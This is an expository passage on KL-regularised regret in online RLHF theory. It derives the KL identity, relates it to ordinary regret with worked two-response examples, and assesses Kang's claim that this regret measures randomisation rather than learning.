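# KL-regularised regret in online preference learning: what it measures, and how it relates learning cost to exploration

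## What does an online preference learner do, and what is regret?

KL-regularised regret measures performance in the theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for training a language model to favour the responses people prefer. In online RLHF, the model keeps generating responses, people keep comparing them, and training continues on their judgements. Regret is the total amount by which the model falls short of an ideal during this process. In the KL-regularised version, the ideal is a model that earns high reward while staying close to the starting model.

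Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that KL-regularised regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, even when the learner does not deliberately explore. Kang (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that this growth tracks how fast the learner recovers an entire randomised policy, and that the learner may know which response is best long before then. Judging this argument requires some detail about the learning procedure, as well as the older notion of regret from which KL-regularised regret departs.

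### The learning loop

A policy is a rule that assigns to every prompt x a probability distribution over responses a. A language model is a policy in this sense. Alignment starts from a reference policy π₀, usually a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. In the version of the loop that Kang analyses, round t goes like this:

1. A prompt arrives at random from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know.
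2. The current policy π_t generates two responses to it, independently of each other.
3. An annotator picks the response she prefers.
4. The learner adds this comparison to all the earlier ones and refits a reward function, a numerical score for each prompt and response, on the whole collection.
5. The learner computes the next policy by reweighting π₀ towards responses with high fitted scores.

Before the first comparison the fitted reward is zero everywhere, so the first policy is π₀ itself.

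Step 5 penalises distance from π₀ in every round, not distance from the previous round's policy. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a penalty on distance from the previous policy limits only each single step, so the steps accumulate and the reward estimate eventually dominates the policy. A fixed reference keeps the restraint equally strong in every round.

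Details vary between papers. Wu and colleagues take one response from the current policy and the other from π₀, and compute regret for the current policy only. Real pipelines work in batches. Xiong and colleagues cite the teams behind Claude and LLaMA 2, who gave crowdworkers new models about once a week. One comparison per round, with an exact refit after each, is an idealisation that makes the mathematics tractable.

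### From comparisons to rewards

The annotator never gives a score, so the refit in step 4 needs an assumption that links choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(x,a) − R(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal reward, the annotator picks either with probability one half. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being picked, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. A difference of 0.1 gives it only 52.5%, so the annotator would have to compare that pair about 1,600 times before the 2.5-point lead over 50% amounted to two standard errors.

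To fit the reward, the learner uses maximum likelihood. It picks, from some class of candidate functions, the one that minimises the sum of −log σ(R(x, winner) − R(x, loser)) over all comparisons so far. (Some patterns of preference, such as circular ones, fit no reward function; the model simply assumes them away.)

Only differences of reward enter the formula. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a given prompt changes no choice probability, so preference data cannot determine the overall level of the rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and, under the KL penalty introduced below, the same optimal policy. This lets Kang shift every reward so that its average under π₀ is zero, without changing the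 ranking of responses. Preference data can determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling them all would change that 73% to 88%.

### The KL penalty and the Gibbs policy

Developers subtract a penalty for departing from the reference because the fitted score is an estimate. It is most reliable on the kinds of responses that annotators have seen, and a policy that only maximises the score tends to produce other kinds. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a "safety reward", whose maximiser tends to decline every question. They also mention models that repeat pleasing but irrelevant words because a flawed reward model scores them highly.

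The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At a single prompt,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_a π(a|x) log [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)],

which is the average, over responses that π generates, of the log-ratio between the two probabilities. It equals zero when the policies agree and is positive otherwise. It becomes infinite if π puts any probability on a response that π₀ rules out. Suppose the reference splits evenly between two responses and the policy splits 90 to 10. The divergence is then 0.37 with natural logarithms. With the roles swapped it is 0.51, so this is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and the order of the arguments matters.

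The KL-regularised value of a policy is its expected reward minus a multiple of this divergence, averaged over prompts:

J(π) = E[R(x,a)] − (1/η) E[KL(π‖π₀)].

The maximiser has a closed form, and a short argument finds it. Take the best policy and move a sliver of probability from one response to another. The reward changes by the difference between the two scores, and the penalty changes by 1/η times the difference between the two log-ratios. At the optimum no such transfer helps in either direction, so the quantity

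R(x,a) − (1/η) log [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)]

must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives

π_R(a|x) = π₀(a|x) exp(ηR(x,a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the Gibbs policy of the reward R. When R is the true reward, its Gibbs policy is the soft optimum, π*.

Suppose there are two responses with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. The Gibbs policy then chooses the better one 73% of the time at η = 1 and 95% of the time at η = 3, but never 100% of the time at any finite η. More generally, Wu and colleagues state that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio π_R/π₀ stays between e^(−η) and e^η for every response. At η = 1, no response can lose more than about 63% of its original probability. The best policy under this objective is therefore random, whereas an ordinary bandit problem always has a deterministic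 optimal policy.

Here η always denotes the inverse strength of the penalty. A small η keeps the policy near the reference, and a large η lets it move further away to increase reward. Kang and Wu and colleagues use the same convention, as does *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026), a study of regularisers other than KL. Other papers use different notation, which is easy to miss when comparing bounds. Rafailov and colleagues multiply the penalty by β, which equals 1/η, and Xiong and colleagues use η for the penalty weight itself. When Xiong and colleagues observe that the policy concentrates on reward as η approaches zero, this corresponds to η going to infinity in the notation used here.

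### "Greedy" does not mean deterministic

In computer science, a greedy choice is the one that looks best in the short term. An algorithm that always chooses greedily might never retry an option that did badly at first by chance. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the standard remedy, an "epsilon-greedy" algorithm, which usually takes the option with the best average so far but occasionally picks one at random.

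The RLHF literature uses "greedy" differently. In greedy sampling, as Wu and colleagues define it, the learner computes the Gibbs policy for its current reward estimate and samples from that policy. It does not add an exploration bonus, which would raise the scores of uncertain responses so that they come up more often, but its sampling is still random. In the two-response example with η = 1, a greedy learner that has estimated the rewards perfectly still generates the worse response 27% of the time. This happens because the KL penalty keeps it near the reference, and the comparisons it gathers in the process are a by-product.

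### Why exact DPO is the same procedure

Many developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. On paper the two approaches coincide. Take logarithms in the formula for the Gibbs policy and rearrange:

R(x,a) = (1/η) log [π_R(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] + (1/η) log Z(x).

The last term is awkward, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry needs only differences. Subtract the same expression for a second response b and it cancels:

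R(x,a) − R(x,b) = (1/η) { log [π_R(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − log [π_R(b|x) / π₀(b|x)] }.

Substituting the right-hand side into the maximum-likelihood loss gives a loss on the policy instead of the reward. Its value for each policy equals the original loss for the reward that generated that policy. Minimising over a class of rewards is therefore equivalent to minimising over the Gibbs policies of those rewards.

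Kang extends this to the online loop. The two losses agree on every possible history of comparisons, so if both learners see the same data and break ties the same way, they deploy identical policies in every round. A regret bound for exact greedy RLHF therefore holds for exact online DPO without a new proof. However, the equivalence requires exact minimisation over matching classes, and Kang states that approximate implementations need not return the same policies. For example, two neural networks trained for a limited number of gradient steps, one on each loss, may well learn different policies.

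### Ordinary regret

Regret comes from the study of multi-armed bandits, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs. In the basic model that Slivkins sets out, an algorithm has K options, or arms, and T rounds. Each round it picks one arm and observes only that arm's reward. Its regret is the expected total reward of playing the best arm in all T rounds minus the sum of the expected rewards of the arms it played.

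For a preference learner the arms are responses and each round brings a new prompt. Ordinary regret becomes

Σ_t E[ max_a R(x,a) − Σ_a π_t(a|x) R(x,a) ],

the best response's reward minus the expected reward of the deployed policy, summed over rounds. The KL term plays no part in it.

Regret is a sum over rounds because the learner has to act while it is still learning. In medical trials, the original application, each round is a patient who receives a treatment, and a score for the final policy alone would ignore what happened to the patients during the trial. An algorithm that first tries every arm N times and then commits to the apparent winner is more likely to choose well if N is large, but the extra trials of worse arms add to its regret. Slivkins shows that with the best choice of N, regret grows at most like T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. An algorithm that drops bad arms as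 soon as the evidence allows reduces this to about √T. At T = 10,000, the two rates give roughly 460 and 100, leaving out constants and logarithms.

Theorists mostly care about how regret grows with T:

| Regret grows like | Total at T = 100 | Total at T = 10,000 | Loss per round near T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 100 | 10,000 | 1 |
| √T | 10 | 100 | 0.005 |
| log T | 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| a constant, say 5 | 5 | 5 | practically 0 |

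Linear growth in regret means that the learner never improves on average. Under √T growth, the loss per round shrinks towards zero, but going from 100 to 10,000 rounds still multiplies total regret by ten. Under log T growth, the same increase only doubles it. Regret is logarithmic when the loss in round t falls like 1/t, because the sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T. Constant regret requires a faster decline. For example, losses that fall exponentially have a finite sum, so total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds are run.

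The rates leave out constants, which can matter more than the rates themselves. A regret of 100 log T stays above √T until T passes about two million. In bandits, the constant in front of log T also depends on the problem. The elimination algorithm in Slivkins satisfies two bounds. One is of order √(KT log T) and holds whatever the rewards are. The other is log T multiplied by the sum of 1/gap over the inferior arms, where an arm's gap is how far its expected reward falls below the best. With two arms and a gap of 0.1, the multiplier is 10 and the bound is useful. With a gap of 0.001, the multiplier is 1,000 and the bound at T = 10,000 exceeds 9,000, although playing the wrong arm in every round would give a regret of only 10.

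No algorithm can guarantee that ordinary regret grows more slowly than √T on every problem. Wu and colleagues obtain log T growth for KL-regularised regret, with a constant that does not depend on the gaps. The two results are compatible because the two kinds of regret compare the learner with different benchmarks. A learner that samples from a Gibbs policy keeps generating inferior responses even once it knows the reward exactly, so its ordinary regret grows in proportion to T. KL-regularised regret compares it with the soft optimum, which also generates inferior responses.

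## How is KL-regularised regret defined, and what does it equal?

KL-regularised regret adds up, over the rounds, how far the deployed policy falls short of the soft optimum in KL-regularised value:

Reg(T) = Σ_t [ J(π*) − J(π_t) ].

J uses the true reward rather than the learner's estimate, so nobody can compute this regret while training a real model. It is used in proofs and in simulations where the experimenter chose the reward function. J also averages over prompts and over all the responses a policy might generate, so the regret in round t doesn't depend on which responses were sampled in that round. Total regret is still random, because the comparisons affect the fitted reward and therefore the later policies. Kang takes an expectation over whole runs, while Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove bounds that hold with high probability.

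### The KL identity

The definition compares two values, each of which mixes reward with a penalty. Their difference turns out to be a single divergence, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Fix a prompt x and write the true reward in terms of its own Gibbs policy, as in the derivation of DPO:

R(x,a) = (1/η) log [π*(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] + (1/η) log Z(x).

Now take any policy π. Its value at this prompt is

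Σ_a π(a|x) { R(x,a) − (1/η) log [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] }.

Substitute the expression for R. The reference probability π₀(a|x) appears in both logarithms and cancels, which leaves

(1/η) log Z(x) − (1/η) Σ_a π(a|x) log [π(a|x) / π*(a|x)].

The sum on the right is KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π at all, and when π is the soft optimum the second term vanishes. So (1/η) log Z(x) is the best achievable value at x, a formula that Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, also use. Subtracting and averaging over prompts gives

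J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η) E[ KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x)) ].

The regret in each round is therefore 1/η times the KL divergence of the deployed policy from the soft optimum. This holds for any policy that gives only responses π₀ can also give, whether or not it is the Gibbs policy of some reward.

The regret is never negative because a KL divergence is never negative. The bound on the KL divergence follows from log u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. The identity also implies that the soft optimum is the only maximiser of J.

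Regret is zero only when the learner's policy gives every response the same probability as π* does, on essentially every prompt. A learner that ranks the responses correctly still has positive regret if its probabilities differ from those of π*. With three or more responses, this can happen even when the best response has the right probability, because the learner can divide the remainder wrongly among the others.

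The learner cannot recover the absolute level of the rewards from preference data, but does not need it. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes J(π*) and J(π) by the same amount, so the regret stays the same.

The order of the arguments in KL(π‖π*) also matters. Because the learner's policy comes first, a learner that never generates some response still has finite regret, whereas swapping the arguments would make the divergence infinite. The regret is infinite only if the learner generates a response that π₀ rules out. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Gibbs policy with a bounded reward never does this. The regret of such a policy is also bounded. If the true and fitted rewards both lie between 0 and 1, π and π* are each within a factor of e^η of π₀, so they differ from each other by at most a factor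 of e^(2η). The divergence is then at most 2η, and the regret in any round is at most 2.

### Reward difference and penalty difference

Writing out J on both sides gives a second way to divide up the same quantity:

J(π*) − J(π) = { E_π*[R] − E_π[R] } + (1/η) { KL(π‖π₀) − KL(π*‖π₀) },

again averaged over prompts. The first bracket is the reward that the learner gives up relative to the soft optimum. The second, with its factor of 1/η, is the extra KL penalty that the learner takes on. Either part can be negative, but they cannot both be negative, because the identity guarantees that their sum is at least zero.

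In the two-response example from the previous section, the rewards are 1 and 0, the reference picks each response half the time, and η = 1. Then Z = (e + 1)/2 = 1.859, and the best achievable value is log 1.859 = 0.620. The soft optimum picks the better response with probability 0.731, so its expected reward is also 0.731. Subtracting the KL penalty of 0.111 gives the same value, 0.620.

Compare three other policies:

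- The reference earns 0.5 and pays no penalty. Its value is 0.5, so its regret is 0.120 per round.
- A policy that always chooses the better response earns 1, but its penalty is log 2 = 0.693. Its value is 0.307 and its regret 0.313. The identity gives the same answer faster: KL(π‖π*) is −log 0.731 = 0.313.
- A learner that estimates the reward gap as 1.5 instead of 1 picks the better response with probability 0.818. It earns 0.818 and pays 0.218, so its value is 0.599 and its regret 0.021.

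| Policy | Probability of better response | Reward difference | Penalty difference | KL-regularised regret | Ordinary regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft optimum | 0.731 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.269 |
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.231 | −0.111 | 0.120 | 0.5 |
| Always the better response | 1 | −0.269 | 0.582 | 0.313 | 0 |
| Gap estimated as 1.5 | 0.818 | −0.087 | 0.107 | 0.021 | 0.182 |

(All figures are per round. The two differences may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

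The reference policy has a negative penalty difference because it is closer to π₀ than the soft optimum is. The last two policies have negative reward differences because they earn more reward than the soft optimum. The policy that always chooses the better response has the lowest ordinary regret of the four but the highest KL-regularised regret.

The learner in the last row has the ranking right and earns more reward than the soft optimum, but it still incurs regret because it moves too far from the reference. A learner that knew the rewards exactly but trained with η = 1.5 would deploy the same policy, because the Gibbs policy depends only on the product ηR. Measured at η = 1, it would incur the same regret of 0.021 in every round, since zero regret requires training with the same penalty that is used to measure regret.

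A larger overestimate of the gap can cause more regret than ranking the responses wrongly. If the learner estimates the gap as 5, its regret is 0.280. If it estimates the gap as −0.1, so that it slightly favours the worse response, its regret is only 0.146. Regret therefore depends on how well the learner estimates the size of the gap as well as its sign, whether or not it amounts to a penalty for randomness.

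### How the figures change with η

In this example, ordinary regret is 0.5 for the reference and 0 for always choosing the better response, whatever the value of η. At η = 10, the KL-regularised regrets are close to these, at 0.431 and practically 0. At η = 0.1, the reference has a KL-regularised regret of only 0.0125, while always choosing the better response has a regret of 6.44 per round, although the rewards differ by only 1. Ji and colleagues conclude more generally that the two kinds of regret nearly agree for large η, but that for small η an algorithm with logarithmic KL-regularised regret may be far from optimal on ordinary regret.

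How large η must be before the two agree depends on the reference policy. In the example, π₀ picks the better response half the time. A language model can produce so many texts that a particular long response may have a probability as low as e^(−100). Suppose the best response has this probability and rewards lie between 0 and 1. At η = 10, the soft optimum can raise the probability to at most e^(−90), so a policy that always gave this response would incur a regret of at least 90/10 = 9 per round. An η that gives a weak penalty with two responses can therefore give a very strong one when the learner has to single out one text among so many.

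### Which policy counts

With preference feedback, the learner generates two responses per round, possibly from different policies, so Xiong and colleagues define two versions of the regret. One measures only the shortfall of the "main agent", the policy the learner is trying to improve. The other averages the shortfalls of both policies.

Averaging regret over both policies can give a different growth rate from counting only the first. In the set-up of Wu and colleagues, the second response always comes from π₀. Averaging would therefore add half of the reference policy's regret of 0.120 to every round of the two-response example, so the total would grow linearly even after the learner had found the soft optimum. Wu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both count only the first policy. Kang's loop uses one policy for both responses, so the two definitions give the same regret.

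Some papers drop the Bradley–Terry assumption and allow preferences that no reward function can explain. For this setting, Wang and colleagues replace the reward with the probability that one policy's response beats another's, and treat alignment as a game in which each player also incurs a KL penalty for leaving π₀. The game has a single equilibrium, where both players use the same policy. There, each wins half the time and the penalties cancel, so the value of the game is one half. A policy's regret is how far its value falls below one half against the opponent's best reply.

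Most of this literature uses KL as the regulariser, partly because the closed-form Gibbs formula is convenient. According to *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026), earlier proofs for preference games rely entirely on that formula. The paper shows that fast rates are also possible with any strongly convex regulariser, meaning one whose curvature never falls below some positive constant.

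### Where the criterion came from

Before RLHF, theorists had studied learning from comparisons for years as duelling bandits, with no penalty for leaving a reference policy. Early RLHF theory also left out this penalty and measured how much reward the learner lost. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues formulated RLHF as a contextual bandit problem (a bandit with a new prompt each round) and instead used the KL-regularised objective J to score policies. Zhao and colleagues credit them with the first provably efficient algorithm in this formulation.

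Regret was a side result in that paper. The main theorems guarantee that at least one of the policies produced during training comes close to the soft optimum, since in practice developers want one good model. The cumulative version appears in an appendix. To bound it, Xiong and colleagues used a different exact expression for the shortfall. In the notation used here, if the learner deploys the Gibbs policy π of its estimate R̂, then

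J(π*) − J(π) = E_π*[R − R̂] + E_π[R̂ − R] − (1/η) KL(π*‖π).

This follows from applying the KL identity to the fitted reward, for which π is the optimum. In the example with an estimated gap of 1.5, the two error terms add up to 0.0433, and subtracting the divergence of 0.0226 gives 0.021 again. Xiong and colleagues bounded the error terms with standard bandit tools, which gave a regret bound of order √T minus the divergence. Later papers used the structure of the regularised objective to get slower growth.

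Algorithms with KL penalties predate KL-regularised regret. Ji and colleagues list several earlier analyses of such algorithms that measured success by reward alone, and so were subject to the usual limits on how fast reward can be learned. They credit Tiapkin and colleagues (2023) with the first faster rate under the regularised objective, in a setting where only the final policy counts. Zhao and colleagues then proved a logarithmic bound on cumulative regret for a learner that observes noisy reward scores directly. They chose scores over comparisons because newer applications, such as training models to reason, often have an absolute signal like whether an answer is correct. Regret is defined the same way for both kinds of feedback, which differ only in how the learner estimates R.

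These papers justify the criterion mainly by saying that it matches practice. Zhao and colleagues write that nearly all RLHF work on language models uses the KL-regularised objective. Analysing reward alone would judge the learner by a goal that developers did not set. It would also make the ideal policy deterministic, which Xiong and colleagues consider a poor fit for generative models because their outputs should be diverse as well as good.

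Zhao and colleagues add that training for reward can erode abilities the model already had, a loss known as the "alignment tax". They cite a finding that preference training without regularisation can lower scores on mathematics benchmarks. They also wanted to explain why RLHF needs so little data. They mention models with 52 billion and 671 billion parameters that improved substantially with only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. They argue that theories that reduce the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning cannot explain this.

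Some of the usual arguments for a KL penalty don't apply to the regret. Developers use the penalty partly because their reward model is unreliable far from π₀, which is a good reason to include it in the training objective. But J contains the true reward, which by assumption has no errors to exploit, and J still penalises a policy that moves far from π₀ and earns a high true reward. The argument for keeping the penalty in the regret has to be that π₀ has qualities worth preserving that the true reward leaves out, such as variety or general competence. Where the reward already captures everything that matters, as it may when the only question is whether an answer is correct, the case for measuring regret against the soft optimum is weaker.

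## Does KL-regularised regret charge the learner for being random?

The first version of Kang's paper, from April 2026, claimed that KL-regularised regret "conflates" the statistical cost of learning with exploratory randomisation. It argued that the learner finds the best response after finitely many rounds, and that any further regret is "driven entirely by the randomization" of its policy. Kang wanted to explain why greedy methods work better in practice than a logarithmic bound would suggest. If the logarithm came from randomness alone, the learner would finish learning early.

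The difficulty is that the benchmark, the soft optimum, is random too.

### A learner that knows the reward pays nothing

By the KL identity, a learner that knows the rewards and samples from their Gibbs policy has zero regret in every round, even though it still generates some lower-reward responses. The claim also implies the wrong growth rate. If a fixed amount of randomness added regret, it would add the same amount in every round, and the total would grow linearly rather than logarithmically.

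A policy adds to the regret when it is more or less random than the soft optimum. Suppose that in the two-response example with η = 1, the learner knows the rewards but follows the reference policy in a random 10% of rounds. This makes it slightly too random, and its regret is 0.0013 per round. A policy that always gives the better response also has positive regret, because it is not random enough.

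The same holds for policies that make a sequence of decisions. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version of the identity for this case and credits it to work from 2017 and 2020. The shortfall equals the penalty weight times the divergence between the sequences that the policy and the soft optimum produce, with later steps discounted. A policy that matches the soft optimum at every step therefore has no regret, however random each step is.

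### Where the remaining regret comes from

Suppose there is a single prompt with two responses, and the learner's estimate of the reward gap is off by a small amount e. Let p be the probability that the soft optimum gives the better response. The learner's own probability is then off by about ηp(1 − p)e. For two similar distributions over two responses, the KL divergence is roughly the squared difference in probability divided by 2p(1 − p), so

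regret in the round ≈ (η/2) · p(1 − p) · e².

For an estimated gap of 1.5 instead of 1, this gives 0.025, close to the exact 0.021. The factor p(1 − p) measures how random the soft optimum is, and e² measures how wrong the learner is. A given error produces more regret when the soft optimum is more random, but a learner with no error has no regret. The best argument for the April wording is probably that, at a given error, the regret would vanish if the soft optimum were deterministic.

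Randomness also helps the learner, however. In Kang's loop both responses come from the current policy, and a comparison carries information about the gap only if they differ. Near the soft optimum this happens in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of rounds. If the true gap is Δ, the variance of the estimated gap after t rounds is therefore about 1 / [2p(1 − p) · s · t], where s = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) is the information in one such comparison. Putting this in place of e² gives

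expected regret in round t ≈ η / (4st).

The factor p(1 − p) has cancelled, so in this small example the long-run regret doesn't depend on how random the policy is. With a gap of 1, the result is about 1.27η/t whether the reference policy makes the soft optimum close to a coin toss or nearly deterministic, although the approximation takes many more rounds to become accurate in the nearly deterministic case.

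With more responses, the cancellation need not be exact, but the regret still comes from errors in the fitted reward. For a learner that observes reward scores, Wang and colleagues bound the regret in each round by η times an average squared error of the fitted reward, so the bound is zero when the fitted reward is exact.

### The revised claim

A May follow-up, *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026), repeats the April reading. A footnote states that the residual KL-regularised regret reflects only finite-temperature randomisation and not continued exploration. The paper's main result gives a reason to doubt that inference. It concerns users whose rewards put different weights on the same features of a response, and it is stated in terms of temperature-zero regret, the reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted reward ranks first. This regret stays bounded if the users'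 weights vary enough to reveal every feature that could change a best response. If they don't, Kang proves that every learner in a broad class incurs at least logarithmic regret. Temperature-zero regret evaluates a deterministic choice, so logarithmic growth doesn't by itself show that randomness causes the regret.

By September 2026 Kang had changed the wording of the original paper. In the later text, Kang derives the KL identity and concludes that the learner has to find only the best response under temperature-zero regret, but the whole soft optimum under KL-regularised regret. Kang now writes that the distinction is "not between learning error and an unavoidable randomization cost", which in substance withdraws the April claim.

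One part of the April argument survives: continuing regret need not mean continuing uncertainty about which response is best. Take the two-response example again, with η = 1 and a true gap of 1. The approximations above give these figures:

| | Round 100 | Round 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the estimated gap | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Expected KL-regularised regret in the round | 0.013 | 0.0013 |
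| Chance that the learner ranks the responses wrongly | about 0.3% | less than one in a quadrillion |

Between rounds 1,000 and 10,000, the learner's KL-regularised regret still grows by about 2.9 because it estimates the gap as, say, 0.95 or 1.08 when the true value is 1. Learning only which response is better would have taken far fewer rounds.

Some of the revised wording is still misleading. Kang's conclusion describes learning a reward model and recovering the randomised policy as two separate problems that KL-regularised regret combines, and a table lists "learning reward model" as the target of temperature-zero regret. But for a fixed η and reference policy, the soft optimum determines every reward difference, by the same rearrangement that leads to DPO, so recovering the soft optimum exactly is the same problem as learning the reward function exactly, up to a constant for each prompt.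 Finding the response with the highest reward is easier, because it requires knowing much less than the full reward function.

At a given level of accuracy, KL-regularised regret can also be much smaller than the loss from committing to the top-ranked response. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give any of 1,000 responses, one of which has reward 1 while the rest have reward 0. If the learner has not discovered the good response, it rates all of them about equally and deploys roughly the reference policy. At η = 1 its KL-regularised regret is only 0.0007 per round, because the soft optimum rarely gives the good response either. If the learner had to commit to its top-ranked response, it would probably choose one of the other 999 and lose the full reward of 1. A learner can therefore have very small KL-regularised regret without knowing the best response, and it can also know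 the best response and still have positive regret.

No one seems to have published a reply to Kang's paper yet. Wang and colleagues prove new bounds on the same regret in a September 2026 paper, but their survey of related work does not include Kang's paper.

### Ordinary regret does charge for fixed randomness

Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best response. To see what randomness contributes, add and subtract the soft optimum's expected reward:

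ordinary regret = T · E[ max_a R(x,a) − E_π*[R] ] + Σ_t E[ E_π*[R] − E_π_t[R] ].

The first expectation is the softness price, the reward per round that the soft optimum gives up by being random. It depends on the rewards, the reference policy and η, but not on any data, so more comparisons cannot reduce it. In the two-response example it is 0.269 per round at η = 1, or about 2,690 over 10,000 rounds, and even a learner that knows the rewards from the start gives up the full amount. The April version attributed this unavoidable loss from randomness to KL-regularised regret.

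The second sum is a learning term and can be negative. A learner that estimates the gap as 1.5 gets more expected reward than the soft optimum. As further comparisons bring the estimate down to the correct value of 1, its ordinary regret rises from 0.182 to 0.269 per round. Ordinary regret therefore penalises randomness, but it is a poor measure of learning for this kind of policy because a better estimate can increase it.

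A possible compromise is to keep only the learning term. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes a common situation in which the developer wants to compete with the regularised policy but cares only about the unregularised cost. The learning term fits this aim because it compares the learner with the soft optimum and leaves out the penalty. But a learner can do well on it by ignoring the penalty and moving too far from the reference.

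### An inequality between the two regrets

A bound on KL-regularised regret also limits ordinary regret, at the price of an extra term. Let a* be the best response to prompt x. A policy that always gives a* has reward R(x,a*), and its divergence from the reference is log(1/π₀(a*|x)). The soft optimum has the highest KL-regularised value of any policy, so its value at this prompt is at least

R(x,a*) − (1/η) log(1/π₀(a*|x)).

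(The formula (1/η) log Z(x) for that value leads to the same bound, if one drops every term of Z(x) except the one for a*.) The learner's value, on the other hand, is at most its expected reward, because the penalty is never negative. Combining the two facts, averaging over prompts and summing over rounds gives

ordinary regret ≤ KL-regularised regret + (T/η) · E[ log(1/π₀(a*|x)) ].

If several responses tie for best, their combined probability can replace π₀(a*|x). This makes a large difference when the reward is whether a response is correct. A model may give each correct response a tiny probability and still be correct 30% of the time. The extra term is then log(1/0.3)/η, or about 1.2/η per round.

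The soft optimum has zero KL-regularised regret, so applying the inequality to it shows that the extra term is an upper bound on the softness price. How tight the bound is depends on the rewards. In the table, the reference policy is equally likely to give each response.

| Responses and rewards | η | Softness price per round | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses, rewards 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.693 |
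| | 3 | 0.047 | 0.231 |
| | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 responses, one with reward 1 and the rest 0 | 1 | 0.997 | 6.91 |
| | 3 | 0.980 | 2.30 |
| | 10 | 0.043 | 0.691 |
| 1,000 responses, rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.418 | 6.91 |
| | 3 | 0.281 | 2.30 |
| | 10 | 0.099 | 0.691 |

With two well-separated responses, the reward lost to randomness falls exponentially as η grows, and the bound is very loose. When many responses are nearly as good as the best one, the loss falls only like 1/η, as the bound does. For rewards between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 is of no use, because no policy can lose more than 1 per round.

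### Logarithmic and linear at the same time

The inequality allows ordinary regret to grow linearly while KL-regularised regret grows logarithmically, but it doesn't show that this has to happen. For that one needs a limit on the learning term. Pinsker's inequality provides it: if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards of two policies differ by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between them. In each round this divergence is η times the KL-regularised regret. Summing over rounds with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the learning term is at most

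√(ηT · Reg(T) / 2)

in either direction. If Reg(T) is logarithmic, this grows only like √(T log T), so it cannot cancel a softness price that grows like T.

In the two-response example with η = 1, suppose the KL-regularised regret over 10,000 rounds is 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. The learning term is then between −215 and 215. Adding the softness term of about 2,690 puts ordinary regret between about 2,475 and 2,905.

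Ji and colleagues caution that a learner with low KL-regularised regret might not have low ordinary regret. This argument shows that, for a fixed η and a positive softness price, it cannot have both in the long run. Conversely, a learner whose ordinary regret grows more slowly than T must eventually earn more reward than the soft optimum, by about the softness price. This keeps its policy a fixed distance from the soft optimum, so its KL-regularised regret grows linearly. A developer who cares about both criteria has to choose η with this conflict in mind.

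The conflict disappears if η grows with the number of rounds, T. Ji and colleagues study a K-armed bandit in which the learner observes noisy rewards and uses an exploration bonus. For η below √(T/K), they bound the learner's KL-regularised regret by about ηK log²T, up to further logarithmic factors. With a uniform reference policy, we can use the inequality above to bound ordinary regret by adding T log K/η. Raising η increases the first term and reduces the second. They balance when η is close to √(T/K), up to logarithmic factors, giving a total of about √(KT), the usual rate for ordinary regret in bandits.

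The same choice of η does not work for the known bounds on greedy sampling. The bound Wang and colleagues prove contains the factor e^(2η), which grows much faster than T when η = √(T/K).

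## Why can KL-regularised regret grow only logarithmically?

KL-regularised regret grows slowly because the loss in each round is proportional to the square of the error in the fitted reward, so small errors cause very little loss. The squared error falls like 1/t as data accumulate, and summing 1/t over T rounds gives about log T. This requires the learner to keep collecting useful data, which greedy sampling does as long as η is not too large.

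### The loss is proportional to the squared error

For two responses, a small error e in the estimated gap led to a regret of about (η/2) · p(1 − p) · e². The error is squared in the general case too, because small policy changes around the soft optimum hardly change J.

For the exact formula, let Δ = R̂ − R be the error in the fitted reward, and let π_s be the Gibbs policy of R + sΔ. At s = 0 this is the soft optimum, and at s = 1 it is the learner's policy π̂. By the KL identity, π_s falls short by (1/η) E[KL(π_s‖π*)]. Differentiating with respect to s gives

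d/ds [J(π*) − J(π_s)] = ηs · E[Var_{π_s}(Δ)].

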